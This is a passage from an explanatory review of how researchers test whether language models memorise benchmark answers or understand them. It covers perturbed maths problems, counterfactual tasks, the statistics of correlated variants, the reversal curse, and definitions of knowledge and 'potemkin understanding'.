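Some of these problems are less clear than the one about kiwis. One asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins, and adds that the buyers plan to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is \$60, because the donation doesn't change the price. The o1 models left out the donated items and answered \$39. A reader might also think the donation matters, since school problems seldom include irrelevant numbers. These errors suggest that the models learned in training to use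 every number in a problem, which they could do without memorizing any particular problem.

### How many questions are 5,000 variants worth?

The drops with new names and numbers are much smaller, so it matters whether chance could explain them. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the average of the 50 scores with the score on the original problems. For Phi-3-mini, the 50 scores have a standard deviation of 2.94 points, which makes the standard error of their average

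$$\frac{2.94}{\sqrt{50}} = 0.42.$$

The original score of 85% is about ten standard errors above that average, but only if 85% is treated as exact. It comes from just 100 questions and has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the difference of 4.3 points could easily be chance. Ivanova and colleagues made this kind of objection in 2025. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions.

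Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the 25 models and a better statistical method. Their starting point is that variants of the same problem are not independent. A model that cannot solve the pens problem will probably fail most of its 50 variants, and those failures are much weaker evidence than failures on 50 unrelated problems. If there are $m$ variants per template and the results within a template have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ questions are worth roughly

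$$\frac{N}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 50 variants and a correlation of 0.5, chosen here for illustration, 5,000 questions are worth only about 196.

Długosz and colleagues therefore used a mixed model, a regression that lets each template have its own difficulty. In the usual shorthand it is

$$\text{Correct} \sim \text{Variant} + (1 \mid \text{Id}),$$

which stands for

$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct})}{1 - P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, \text{Variant} + u_{\text{Id}}.$$

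Variant is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, and Id identifies the template. The term $u_{\text{Id}}$ is higher for templates the language model tends to answer correctly. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the effect of changing the names and numbers, after accounting for these differences between templates. To see how much $\beta_1$ depends on the choice of problems, the researchers drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and fitted the regression again. They did this 2,000 times, drawing whole templates rather than single questions to keep each template's questions together.

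The effect was significant for 8 of the 20 models. After a correction for running 20 tests, it was significant only for phi-2, a small Microsoft model whose score fell from 60.0% to 39.7%. Gemma 7B's score, which had dropped by a suspicious 24.4 points in the original study, fell by only 0.3 points.

The other models may also have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 did worse on the variants, and the average drop was 5.3 points. With only 100 original problems, a statistical test will often miss a real drop of that size. But the 19 drops are not independent evidence, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, every model would tend to score lower on the variants, even if it had memorised nothing.

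### Larger numbers and other causes

The originals were in fact slightly easier in one respect, because they contained smaller numbers. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the logarithms of the whole numbers in a problem:

$$\gamma = \sum_n \log_{10} n.$$

Sara's problem contains 5, 12, 4 and 7, so $\gamma$ is about 3.2. For Omar's problem, it is about 3.8. Across the benchmark, the numbers in the variants were significantly larger than those in the originals.

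Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed more three-digit answers in the variants but thought the difference too small to matter. They checked the calculations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But if a solution needs four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would account for a noticeable part of a drop of five or eight points.

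When Długosz and colleagues added $\gamma$ to the regression, the effect of the variants was no longer significant for four of the eight models. This does not show that large numbers caused the drop. The variants tend to have both new wording and larger numbers, so the two effects are hard to separate, and an effect can lose significance just because its estimate has become less precise.

They also rewrote the eight worked examples in the prompt. One version reworded the solutions and another listed the given quantities before solving. In two more, the language model wrote a short Python program and a computer did the arithmetic. The table shows how many points four of the models gained or lost on the variants compared with the originals.

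| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | Quantities listed | Simple program | Program with quantities listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | −20.3 | −8.0 | −17.0 | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2B | −7.0 | −10.1 | +2.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −7.9 | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | −7.6 | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 | +0.9 |

The pattern is clearest for phi-2, which did much worse on the variants when it had to calculate for itself but not when a computer did the arithmetic, so arithmetic is the likely cause. Gemma 2B stopped doing worse once the examples listed the quantities, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to which object. For Gemma 2 9B, neither larger numbers nor any of the new prompts produced a significant effect, and Długosz and colleagues conclude that it had learned patterns from its training data. But its drop of 5.5 points with the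 reworded examples isn't much smaller than the original 7.9, so the evidence that the prompt made the difference is weak.

Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the original questions fell from 55% to 21% with the reworded examples and to 16% with listed quantities, and it often gave no answer. The researchers suspect that it struggled to follow the new format and solve the problem at the same time. This explanation may be right, but it is more about the prompt than the altered problems.

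All 20 models were open-weight with at most 27 billion parameters, and none was recent. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses or the harder variants, so their criticism applies to the smallest effect that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported but not to the largest.

### New rules for an old task

If a tester changes the rules of a task, a memorised answer will usually be wrong. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 tasks. They call the altered versions counterfactual, meaning only that the conditions differ from the usual ones. In one, the model had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. The sum of 35 and 47 is 82 in base 10 but 83 in base 9, because 5 and 7 make one nine and three ones.

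Other tasks involved chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, chords on a guitar with unusual tuning, and programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In a logic task, the researchers rewrote the premises to contradict common sense.

A model might fail because it ignored the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues gave each model an easier question that also depended on the rule, such as which number comes after 28 in base 9 (the answer is 30). GPT-4 usually passed these checks. With few exceptions, it still did worse under the new rules than under the normal ones, as did GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and a version of Google's PaLM 2. Accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On most tasks, though, the models did better than chance under the new rules, so they had learned something more general than a list of answers.

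The new tasks may also be harder, which Wu and colleagues concede is difficult to rule out. Sums in base 9 are longer on average, and base 11 has an extra digit. To name a note in a familiar tune in a new key, a model may have to recall it in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one.

Comparing bases avoids much of this problem. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to ordinary arithmetic. If unfamiliar digits and longer sums were the main trouble, we would expect base 16, which needs six extra digits written as letters, to be harder than base 11, and base 9 to fall between 8 and 10. GPT-4 also did best with the altered guitar tuning that guitarists use most. Frequency in the training data seems to matter more here than difficulty.

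*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) offers a reason to expect this. It argues that a language model's strengths and weaknesses follow from its training task, next-word prediction. On this view, a model's mistakes with rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, are less surprising than its ability to use the cipher at all.

Solved examples narrowed the gap in the addition task, but it remained large for bases 9, 11 and 16 even with 16 examples. Across tasks, models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do well under the new ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can reason and recite at the same time, in varying proportions.

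### Small edits that need a new method

A tester can also keep the rules of mathematics and change a single condition so that the old solution fails. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctoral students write two variants of each of 279 competition problems. The original method still solves the simple variant but not the hard one, even though the hard variant's text has changed very little. Both variants have different answers from the original problem, so a memorised answer is always wrong.

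In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them, picked at random, give presentations. The chance that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. The hard variant gives the presenters an order and requires the second to sit next to both the first and the third. There are $10 \times 9 \times 8 = 720$ ways to choose presenters in order, and 20 of them qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes accounted for the three people having to sit together but not for their order, and answered 1/12.

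The table gives the accuracy of six of the 18 models, in percent. The first three produce long thinking before they answer.

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

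All 18 models did clearly worse on the hard variants. But Huang and colleagues had told the students to write problems that need deeper understanding and harder skills, so a drop was likely in any case. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that the hard variants require more complex solutions.

To estimate how much of the drop came from memory, Huang and colleagues read through 20 wrong answers. They attributed 40% of the errors by o1-mini, and 25% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to a method or assumption carried over from the original. Suppose that the 40% is accurate and applies to all of o1-mini's mistakes on the hard variants. Without those errors, its score would have been

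$$78.5 + 0.4 \times 21.5 = 87.1.$$

That is still about eight points below its score on the simple variants. On this estimate, memory explains roughly half of the gap and difficulty the rest, but with a sample of only 20, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The estimate also depends on the reader's judgement. In one of the errors they count, o1-mini listed every solution to an equation when the question required only the smallest. The original required all of them, but a model could also make this mistake through carelessness.

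The simple variants allow a cleaner comparison because they are about as hard as the originals. The MATH benchmark has a training set, which developers may use to train their models, and a test set, which they are supposed to leave out of training. If a model has memorised training problems, small changes to them should lower its accuracy more than similar changes to test problems.

| Model | Training part, original | Training part, simple variant | Test part, original | Test part, simple variant |
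|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 97.4 |

MetaMath 13B, a model built for mathematics, lost 25 points on the training problems and none on the test problems. The students altered both kinds of problem in the same way, so greater difficulty cannot explain the difference. Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern more weakly. For GPT-4o and o1-mini, the differences are small enough to be due to chance, since there were only 164 training problems and 115 test problems. The test problems are also public, so a model may have memorised some problems from both sets, and the comparison would then understate the effect of memory.

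Huang and colleagues also tried putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped almost every model with the simple variants. With the hard ones, it corrected many answers but made many others wrong, and most models improved by less than five points overall. The new errors suggest that the models copied a method that no longer worked. However, the tests with paraphrases showed that some answers change whenever the prompt changes. Adding an unrelated worked example of the same length instead would show how many answers change for that reason alone.

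The models rarely recited the original problem's answer when given a hard variant. For 15 of the 18, such answers made up less than a tenth of the errors. The three exceptions, o1-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, made relatively few errors of other kinds.

### Making the remembered answer wrong

The same idea works for questions about facts. *LASTINGBENCH* (Fang, Sun et al., 2025) applies it to benchmarks where the model reads long documents and answers a question about them. The model is supposed to find the answer in the documents, but it may already have it in its weights.

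Fang and colleagues first removed the documents. GPT-4o still gave exactly the expected answer to 41% of the questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark based on Wikipedia, and 27% of those from MuSiQue, which has more tightly connected chains of facts. The researchers call this leakage, but many of the answers are ordinary facts that the model could have learned outside the benchmarks. In a test of parametric knowledge, answering correctly without the documents would count as a success.

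Next, they restored the documents and changed the question so that it contradicted the original. In the earlier example, the new question might be "At which club did Oasis refuse to play their first gig?", where "the Boardwalk" would be wrong. Some of the new questions had no answer, so the models could reply "I don't know". On HotpotQA, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the old answer 40% of the time, GPT-4o 18% and DeepSeek-V3 13%. These errors are more informative than an ordinary drop in accuracy, because the difficulty of the new question alone wouldn't explain why a model gave the old answer in particular. But the documents still contained that answer, so a model could also have taken it from them after misreading the question.

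To repair the benchmarks, Fang and colleagues rewrote the documents. They found the passage that supports the answer, had a language model write several versions that support a different answer, and kept one. In their illustration, "Dubai" becomes "Mars". A model that relies on the document should now answer "Mars", and one that relies on memory will be marked wrong. They chose between versions using

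$$\text{PPL}(q) - \text{PPL}(q \mid C),$$

where PPL is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the question $q$ is to a model, and $C$ is the rewritten passage. They interpret a high value as a strong contradiction of the model's knowledge. But $\text{PPL}(q)$ is the same for every version, so the rule just selects the passage that makes the question least surprising. That ensures a relevant passage, not necessarily a contradictory one.

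Most models scored lower on the rewritten benchmarks. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V3's score fell by 30% and Claude 3 Haiku's by 27%. Scores fell less when the researchers had the language model pick a random new answer and rewrite the passage to match. Remembering the original answer would not help in either case, so something other than memory must explain the difference. Some rewritten passages may have been harder to believe, or may have contradicted other parts of the documents that still supported the old answer. The total drop therefore overstates how often models had relied on memory.

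### Where newer models improved

According to Huang and colleagues, an early test that Srivastava and colleagues reported in 2024 found that models lost 58% to 80% of their accuracy when the numbers in MATH problems changed. The best model tested was GPT-4. Most of the models in *MATH-Perturb* lost only a few points on simple variants, and o1-preview and o1-mini lost nothing. Huang and colleagues take this as progress, though the two studies used different models and selected their problems differently. The o1-preview model also lost no accuracy when *GSM-Symbolic* added two clauses to problems, whereas Gemma 2 27B lost about 25 points.

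Problems with irrelevant details or changed methods remained harder. Even o1-preview scored 15 points lower with an irrelevant clause than without one, and all three thinking models lost at least 12 points between the simple and hard variants. These three models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so current models may not have the same weaknesses. But a high score on the same variants wouldn't show that the weaknesses are gone. The *GSM-Symbolic* templates and problems have been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them, and a tester would need to write new ones.

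## What a changed answer shows about knowledge

If a model answers a direct question correctly but fails a well-made variant or reverse of it, we could say that it knows the fact but couldn't recall it, or that it never knew the fact and had only learned which word to put after a certain question. Which description fits better depends on why the second answer went wrong and on what we require of something that "knows" a fact.

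### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do with it on a particular occasion. A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake and still know that the past tense of "swim" is "swam". Someone who has never learned Mandarin fails to understand it because they lack competence in the language.

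*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should distinguish what a machine knows from how it performs, as psychologists do with babies and animals. Psychologists remove an obstacle to see whether it was hiding knowledge, and the paper gives two examples. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, they stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they apparently did expect objects to fall. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which suggests that chimpanzees' failure to learn English did reflect a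 missing ability.

Firestone finds similar cases in image recognition and draws three rules from them. The first is to give machines human limits. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can fool a program, but when researchers added a model of the human retina to the program, the changes that still fooled it also fooled people who saw the picture briefly. The second is to give people the machine's limits. Some programs, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels, label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". People given such a list agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. The third is to adapt the task to each. People's ability to recognise a cropped photograph drops suddenly below a certain size. A program's ability dropped just as suddenly when researchers chose the crops by testing the program, but seemed to decline gradually when they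 chose them by testing people. One difference that remained after such checks was that nine networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial.

Like the puppet show, multiple-choice options, first-token cues and thinking often bring out an answer that a language model did not give to a plain question. The fine-tuning experiments of Berglund and colleagues look more like Nim's case, because they found no sign of the correct name in the model's probabilities.

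A model may know that if Alice is Bob's parent then Bob is Alice's child, and still have nothing in its weights that lets it recall Alice when asked about Bob. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) uses controlled experiments to separate understanding the relation from recalling the fact. It concludes that models do understand inverse relations, and that reversal fails because of the order of the training text. This fits the finding that models reverse a statement almost perfectly when it is in the prompt.

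Removing an obstacle can also give a model a different way to succeed. Given a list of options, for example, it may only be checking each one in the direction it learned. Testers therefore need to say which ability they are looking for and which result would count against it. Otherwise they could explain away every failure as a problem of performance.

### Three standards for knowing a fact

Researchers who say that a model "knows" a fact usually apply one of three standards: one correct answer, correct answers to every form of the question, or correct use of the fact in inference. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares this practice with definitions from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge.

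The first standard goes back to LAMA, which counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the gap correctly. The best argument for this standard is that a model can fail for many reasons, but few things other than knowledge lead it to produce an unusual name. However, it also counts lucky guesses as knowledge, especially when a tester tries many wordings. A model can also pass on one correct answer while contradicting it in another. Fierro and colleagues point out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a longer version of the same sentence with Hamburg.

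Requiring correct answers in every form avoids this, and it suits anyone who depends on a model, because users don't know which wording will work. Calderon and colleagues use the first standard for encoding and this one for knowledge. But there is no limit to the possible forms, and each added form is another chance for the model to make a mistake or for the tester to write a bad question, so under a strict enough version of this standard nobody would count as knowing anything.

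The third standard asks whether the model can use the fact. Fierro and colleagues take one version from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who defined knowledge as true belief but held that no belief stands alone. In their version, a model fully believes a statement $p$ only if

1. it has high confidence in $p$,
2. it believes every $q$ that follows from $p$, and
3. it believes no $q$ that implies that $p$ is false.

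A model that has only memorised a sentence fails this standard. If Lionel Messi changes clubs, a model that knows about the move should also change its answers about his league and where he lives. But no person meets the standard either, because it would require anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic to believe every theorem that follows from them.

To show how the definitions differ, Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B whether platypuses are mammals. It answered yes, and also that they have fur and lay eggs, but then answered that mammals do not lay eggs. They conclude that the model does not know that platypuses are mammals, because its other beliefs imply the opposite. This is harsh, because "mammals do not lay eggs" contradicts the other answers only if it means that no mammal does, and many people who know about platypuses would say it as a rough generalisation.

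A more lenient version, based on the work of J. L. Austin, requires only that the relevant consequences are probably right. Llama meets this requirement, but the drawback is that someone has to decide which consequences are relevant. Llama also meets a definition that requires a justification, because it could explain step by step which features make a platypus a mammal.

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects to treating reverse questions as a test of logic, because sentences in ordinary language rarely keep their meaning when reversed. Saying that a mental illness is the same as a physical illness is very different from saying that a physical illness is the same as a mental one. The paper accepts that it may be reasonable to expect truly symmetric knowledge to be reversible. Its objection therefore applies to a general rule for reversing sentences, and much less to a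 question about who composed "Abyssal Melodies", which has the same answer whether the original sentence named the composer or the title first.

Direction also causes a problem for the definition of belief. Fierro and colleagues say that a model believes a statement if it is confident in the statement relative to the alternatives. For the Oasis fact, a model with only a one-way link would be confident when the alternatives are other clubs but unsure when they are other bands, so the definition leaves it unclear whether the model believes the fact.

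Experts do not agree on a standard. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 49% rejected the definition of knowledge as true belief, while 52% of the computer scientists accepted it. The most popular definition, accepted by 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists, requires that the model arrive at a belief because it aims at the truth. Comparing a model's answers can't establish whether it meets this requirement, because the requirement concerns how the model produced them. Asked whether current language models know things, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes, a difference of about one person. The survey left out the requirement to believe everything that follows from a statement, so it did not really test the strictest standard.

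### How much one wrong answer should count

A narrower question has a more definite answer. If a model fails a reverse question, how much less likely is it that its weights hold the fact at all? Bayes' theorem gives the answer once we fix four numbers, all invented here:

- The model has stored 90% of the facts in the test, in at least one direction.
- If it has stored a fact and the reverse question is fair, it answers correctly 70% of the time.
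- If it has not stored the fact, it guesses correctly 4% of the time.
- 5% of the questions are so flawed that the grader marks any answer wrong.

The probability of a wrong answer is then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{stored}) = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.30 = 0.335$$

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{not stored}) = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.96 = 0.962,$$

and the probability that the model has stored a fact it got wrong is

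$$P(\text{stored} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.335}{0.9 \times 0.335 + 0.1 \times 0.962} = 0.76.$$

One failure therefore lowers the probability from 90% to 76%. A correct answer would have raised it to 99.4%. The correct answer is much stronger evidence because a model rarely guesses a name correctly but often fails to recall one it knows. The next table shows the results of changing one or two assumptions at a time.

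| Assumptions | Probability that the fact is stored after one wrong answer |
|---|---|
| As above | 76% |
| No flawed questions | 74% |
| Stored facts always recalled in reverse | 32% |
| Stored facts always recalled, no flawed questions | 0% |
| Only half of the facts stored | 26% |

Flawed questions hardly matter when recall failures are common, but they would matter a great deal for a model that recalled everything it had stored. The assumed recall rate is not far from that of GPT-5, which passed both reverse questions for 74% of the facts it had encoded. The assumed rate of flaws is probably too high for a well-checked benchmark, since Calderon and colleagues discarded fewer than 2% of the facts they inspected by hand after running their automatic filters.

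A second failure on a reworded reverse question would lower the probability to 52% if the two failures were independent, but they rarely are. If the model has no link from the Boardwalk to Oasis, it will fail both wordings for the same reason, and we may learn almost nothing new from the second failure.

The result also depends on what "stored" means. It could mean that the weights hold a link in the reverse direction. Suppose 65% of facts have such a link, and the model uses it successfully 95% of the time when the question is fair. The model still fails about 40% of all reverse questions, as before, but one failure now lowers the probability of a reverse link from 65% to 16%. So if models nearly always use the links they have, a wrong answer is strong evidence that the reverse link is missing, even though it is only weak evidence that the fact is missing. The dispute over lost keys is about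 whether models do use their links this reliably.

### Potemkin understanding

We trust exams to show what people understand, even though exams contain only a few questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask why this works for people and whether it works for models. They study concepts, such as the haiku, rather than single facts, but they regard earlier consistency tests, including work on the reversal curse, as tests of the same problem.

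Their argument starts from the observation that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. In their notation, an interpretation $f$ labels each text as a valid use of the concept or not, $f^*$ is the correct interpretation, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that

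$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

A keystone is a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept. A model might interpret the concept in a way that no person would, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, and conclude that exams designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

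That is slightly more than the argument requires. An exam would still work if models had strange misunderstandings, as long as each one led to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question. A more serious problem is that an interpretation gives each text one fixed verdict, which doesn't allow for slips. If $f$ only describes someone's answers, a person who says "swimmed" once has the wrong interpretation of the past tense.

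Mancoridis and colleagues measured the problem using definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested whether the models could classify examples of a concept, generate examples under given constraints, and edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that were wrong when the definition was right. For classification, where guessing is wrong half the time, they doubled this share so that a rate of 1 means no better than chance. The second column of the table gives the share before doubling.

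| Model | Classification, as reported | Classification, wrong answers | Generation, wrong answers | Editing, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it answered that it did not. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven models built to think at length, did no better overall. All seven are now well behind the leading systems.

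*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in people. It also objects that the paper has no human baseline and that doubling the rates makes them look worse. To undo the doubling, the post halves the rates for classification, generation and editing. But the paper says that it doubled only the classification rates, so the post's figures of about 20% for generation and editing are too low. The post still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly.

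Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the first objection by also testing keystones that required several correct classifications in addition to the definition. Passing these made success on ten further questions only modestly more likely. To address the worry that the tasks were too hard, they give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but these examples can't show how often people would make other mistakes. Part of the answer key is also debatable because it depends on experts' judgements about which psychological biases appear in 40 Reddit posts.

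Two other tests need no human answer key. In the first, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it as one or the other. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and o3-mini in about 2%. In the second, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. Each model also graded a slightly wrong answer that it had written on purpose. The grades were wrong 31% of the time. The paper doubles this figure to 0.62 and calls the result a lower bound on the potemkin rate.

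This figure mixes misunderstanding with leniency, because a model that approves every answer would get the worst expected score, 1. The figure does not mean that at least 62% of answers show a misunderstanding. Gemini 2.0 scored 0.86, which it would get by accepting every correct answer and 86% of the deliberately wrong ones. Leniency might help explain why o3-mini did so well on the first test but scored 0.66 on the second, a contrast that puzzled the LessWrong writer.

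The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reads the potemkin results and the reversal curse as signs that models' understanding is real but uneven and tied to the statistics of their training data. That seems fair, though the potemkin rate counts only cases where the model defined the concept correctly, so it can hide how much the model knows overall. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem in a similar test, which compares questions about what a character in a story believes with questions about what the character will do. It reports the accuracy on each kind of question as well as the difference, since a model that fails everything has no gap.

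### What a fair human comparison would require

People seem to have less extreme trouble with backward recall than fine-tuned models do. Berglund and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Li and Lewandowsky, in which changing the visual and spatial features of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall. People may therefore use different mechanisms for the two. Other primates often fail to reverse something they learned in one temporal order. Much of the human research the paper cites concerns working memory, such as repeating a series of digits. Such tasks are closer to reversing a statement in the prompt, which models do well, than to reversing a fact learned months ago.

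Calderon and colleagues see another parallel in the feeling of knowing, in which people who can't recall an answer predict that they would recognise it. They do not claim that models have the same mechanism.

Critics can also set the human standard too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* notes that people's reasoning also depends on context and on the wording of instructions. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) argues that claims about what algorithms can do need rigorous comparison with people on the same task.

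To get a fair human baseline for the reversal curse, an experimenter would teach people the same invented facts in one order and test them after a delay, without notes, marking their answers the same way as the model's. People and models should have similar levels of direct recall, because someone who remembers nothing also shows no gap between the two directions. People can also turn a fact around in their heads while learning it, whereas ordinary training gives a model no such opportunity. Giving some participants a distracting task during learning would show how much that matters. The experimenter could also follow Firestone's first rule by giving people and the model the same small number of repetitions, though the model might then learn nothing in either direction.

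To test people for potemkins, researchers would have to ask them to define the concepts and then do all three tasks, with graders who did not know whether a person or a model had written each answer. They would also have to compare each person's definitions with that same person's performance on the tasks. If half of a group can only define a haiku and the other half can only write one, the group's averages look consistent even though no member can do both.

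### One failure, a failure rate and a shared pattern

If the question is fair, a single failure refutes the claim that a model answers every form of the question correctly, but not the claim that the model has stored the fact. To refute the second claim, the tester would have to repeat the question, check it for other valid answers, and try a form that removes a likely obstacle to answering.

A failure rate can show how strongly a change of form affects a model, because chance errors tend to cancel out over many facts. The tester still has to allow for the selection effects, random variation and related questions described earlier. Even then, the rate applies only to the kind of fact tested, and a rate for facts from Wikipedia could be quite different from one for facts people ask about at work. The tester also can't tell from the rate which failures come from missing links and which from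 links the model did not use.

When several models show the same pattern, one company's methods are less likely to be the cause. But as with the altered GSM8K problems, the models are not independent confirmations, because they answered the same questions and probably learned from much of the same text. The pattern is better evidence for an explanation when it changes as the explanation predicts. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, for example, accuracy in the two directions became nearly identical once the training data contained both orders. For released models with private training data, that explanation remains an inference from experiments on other models.
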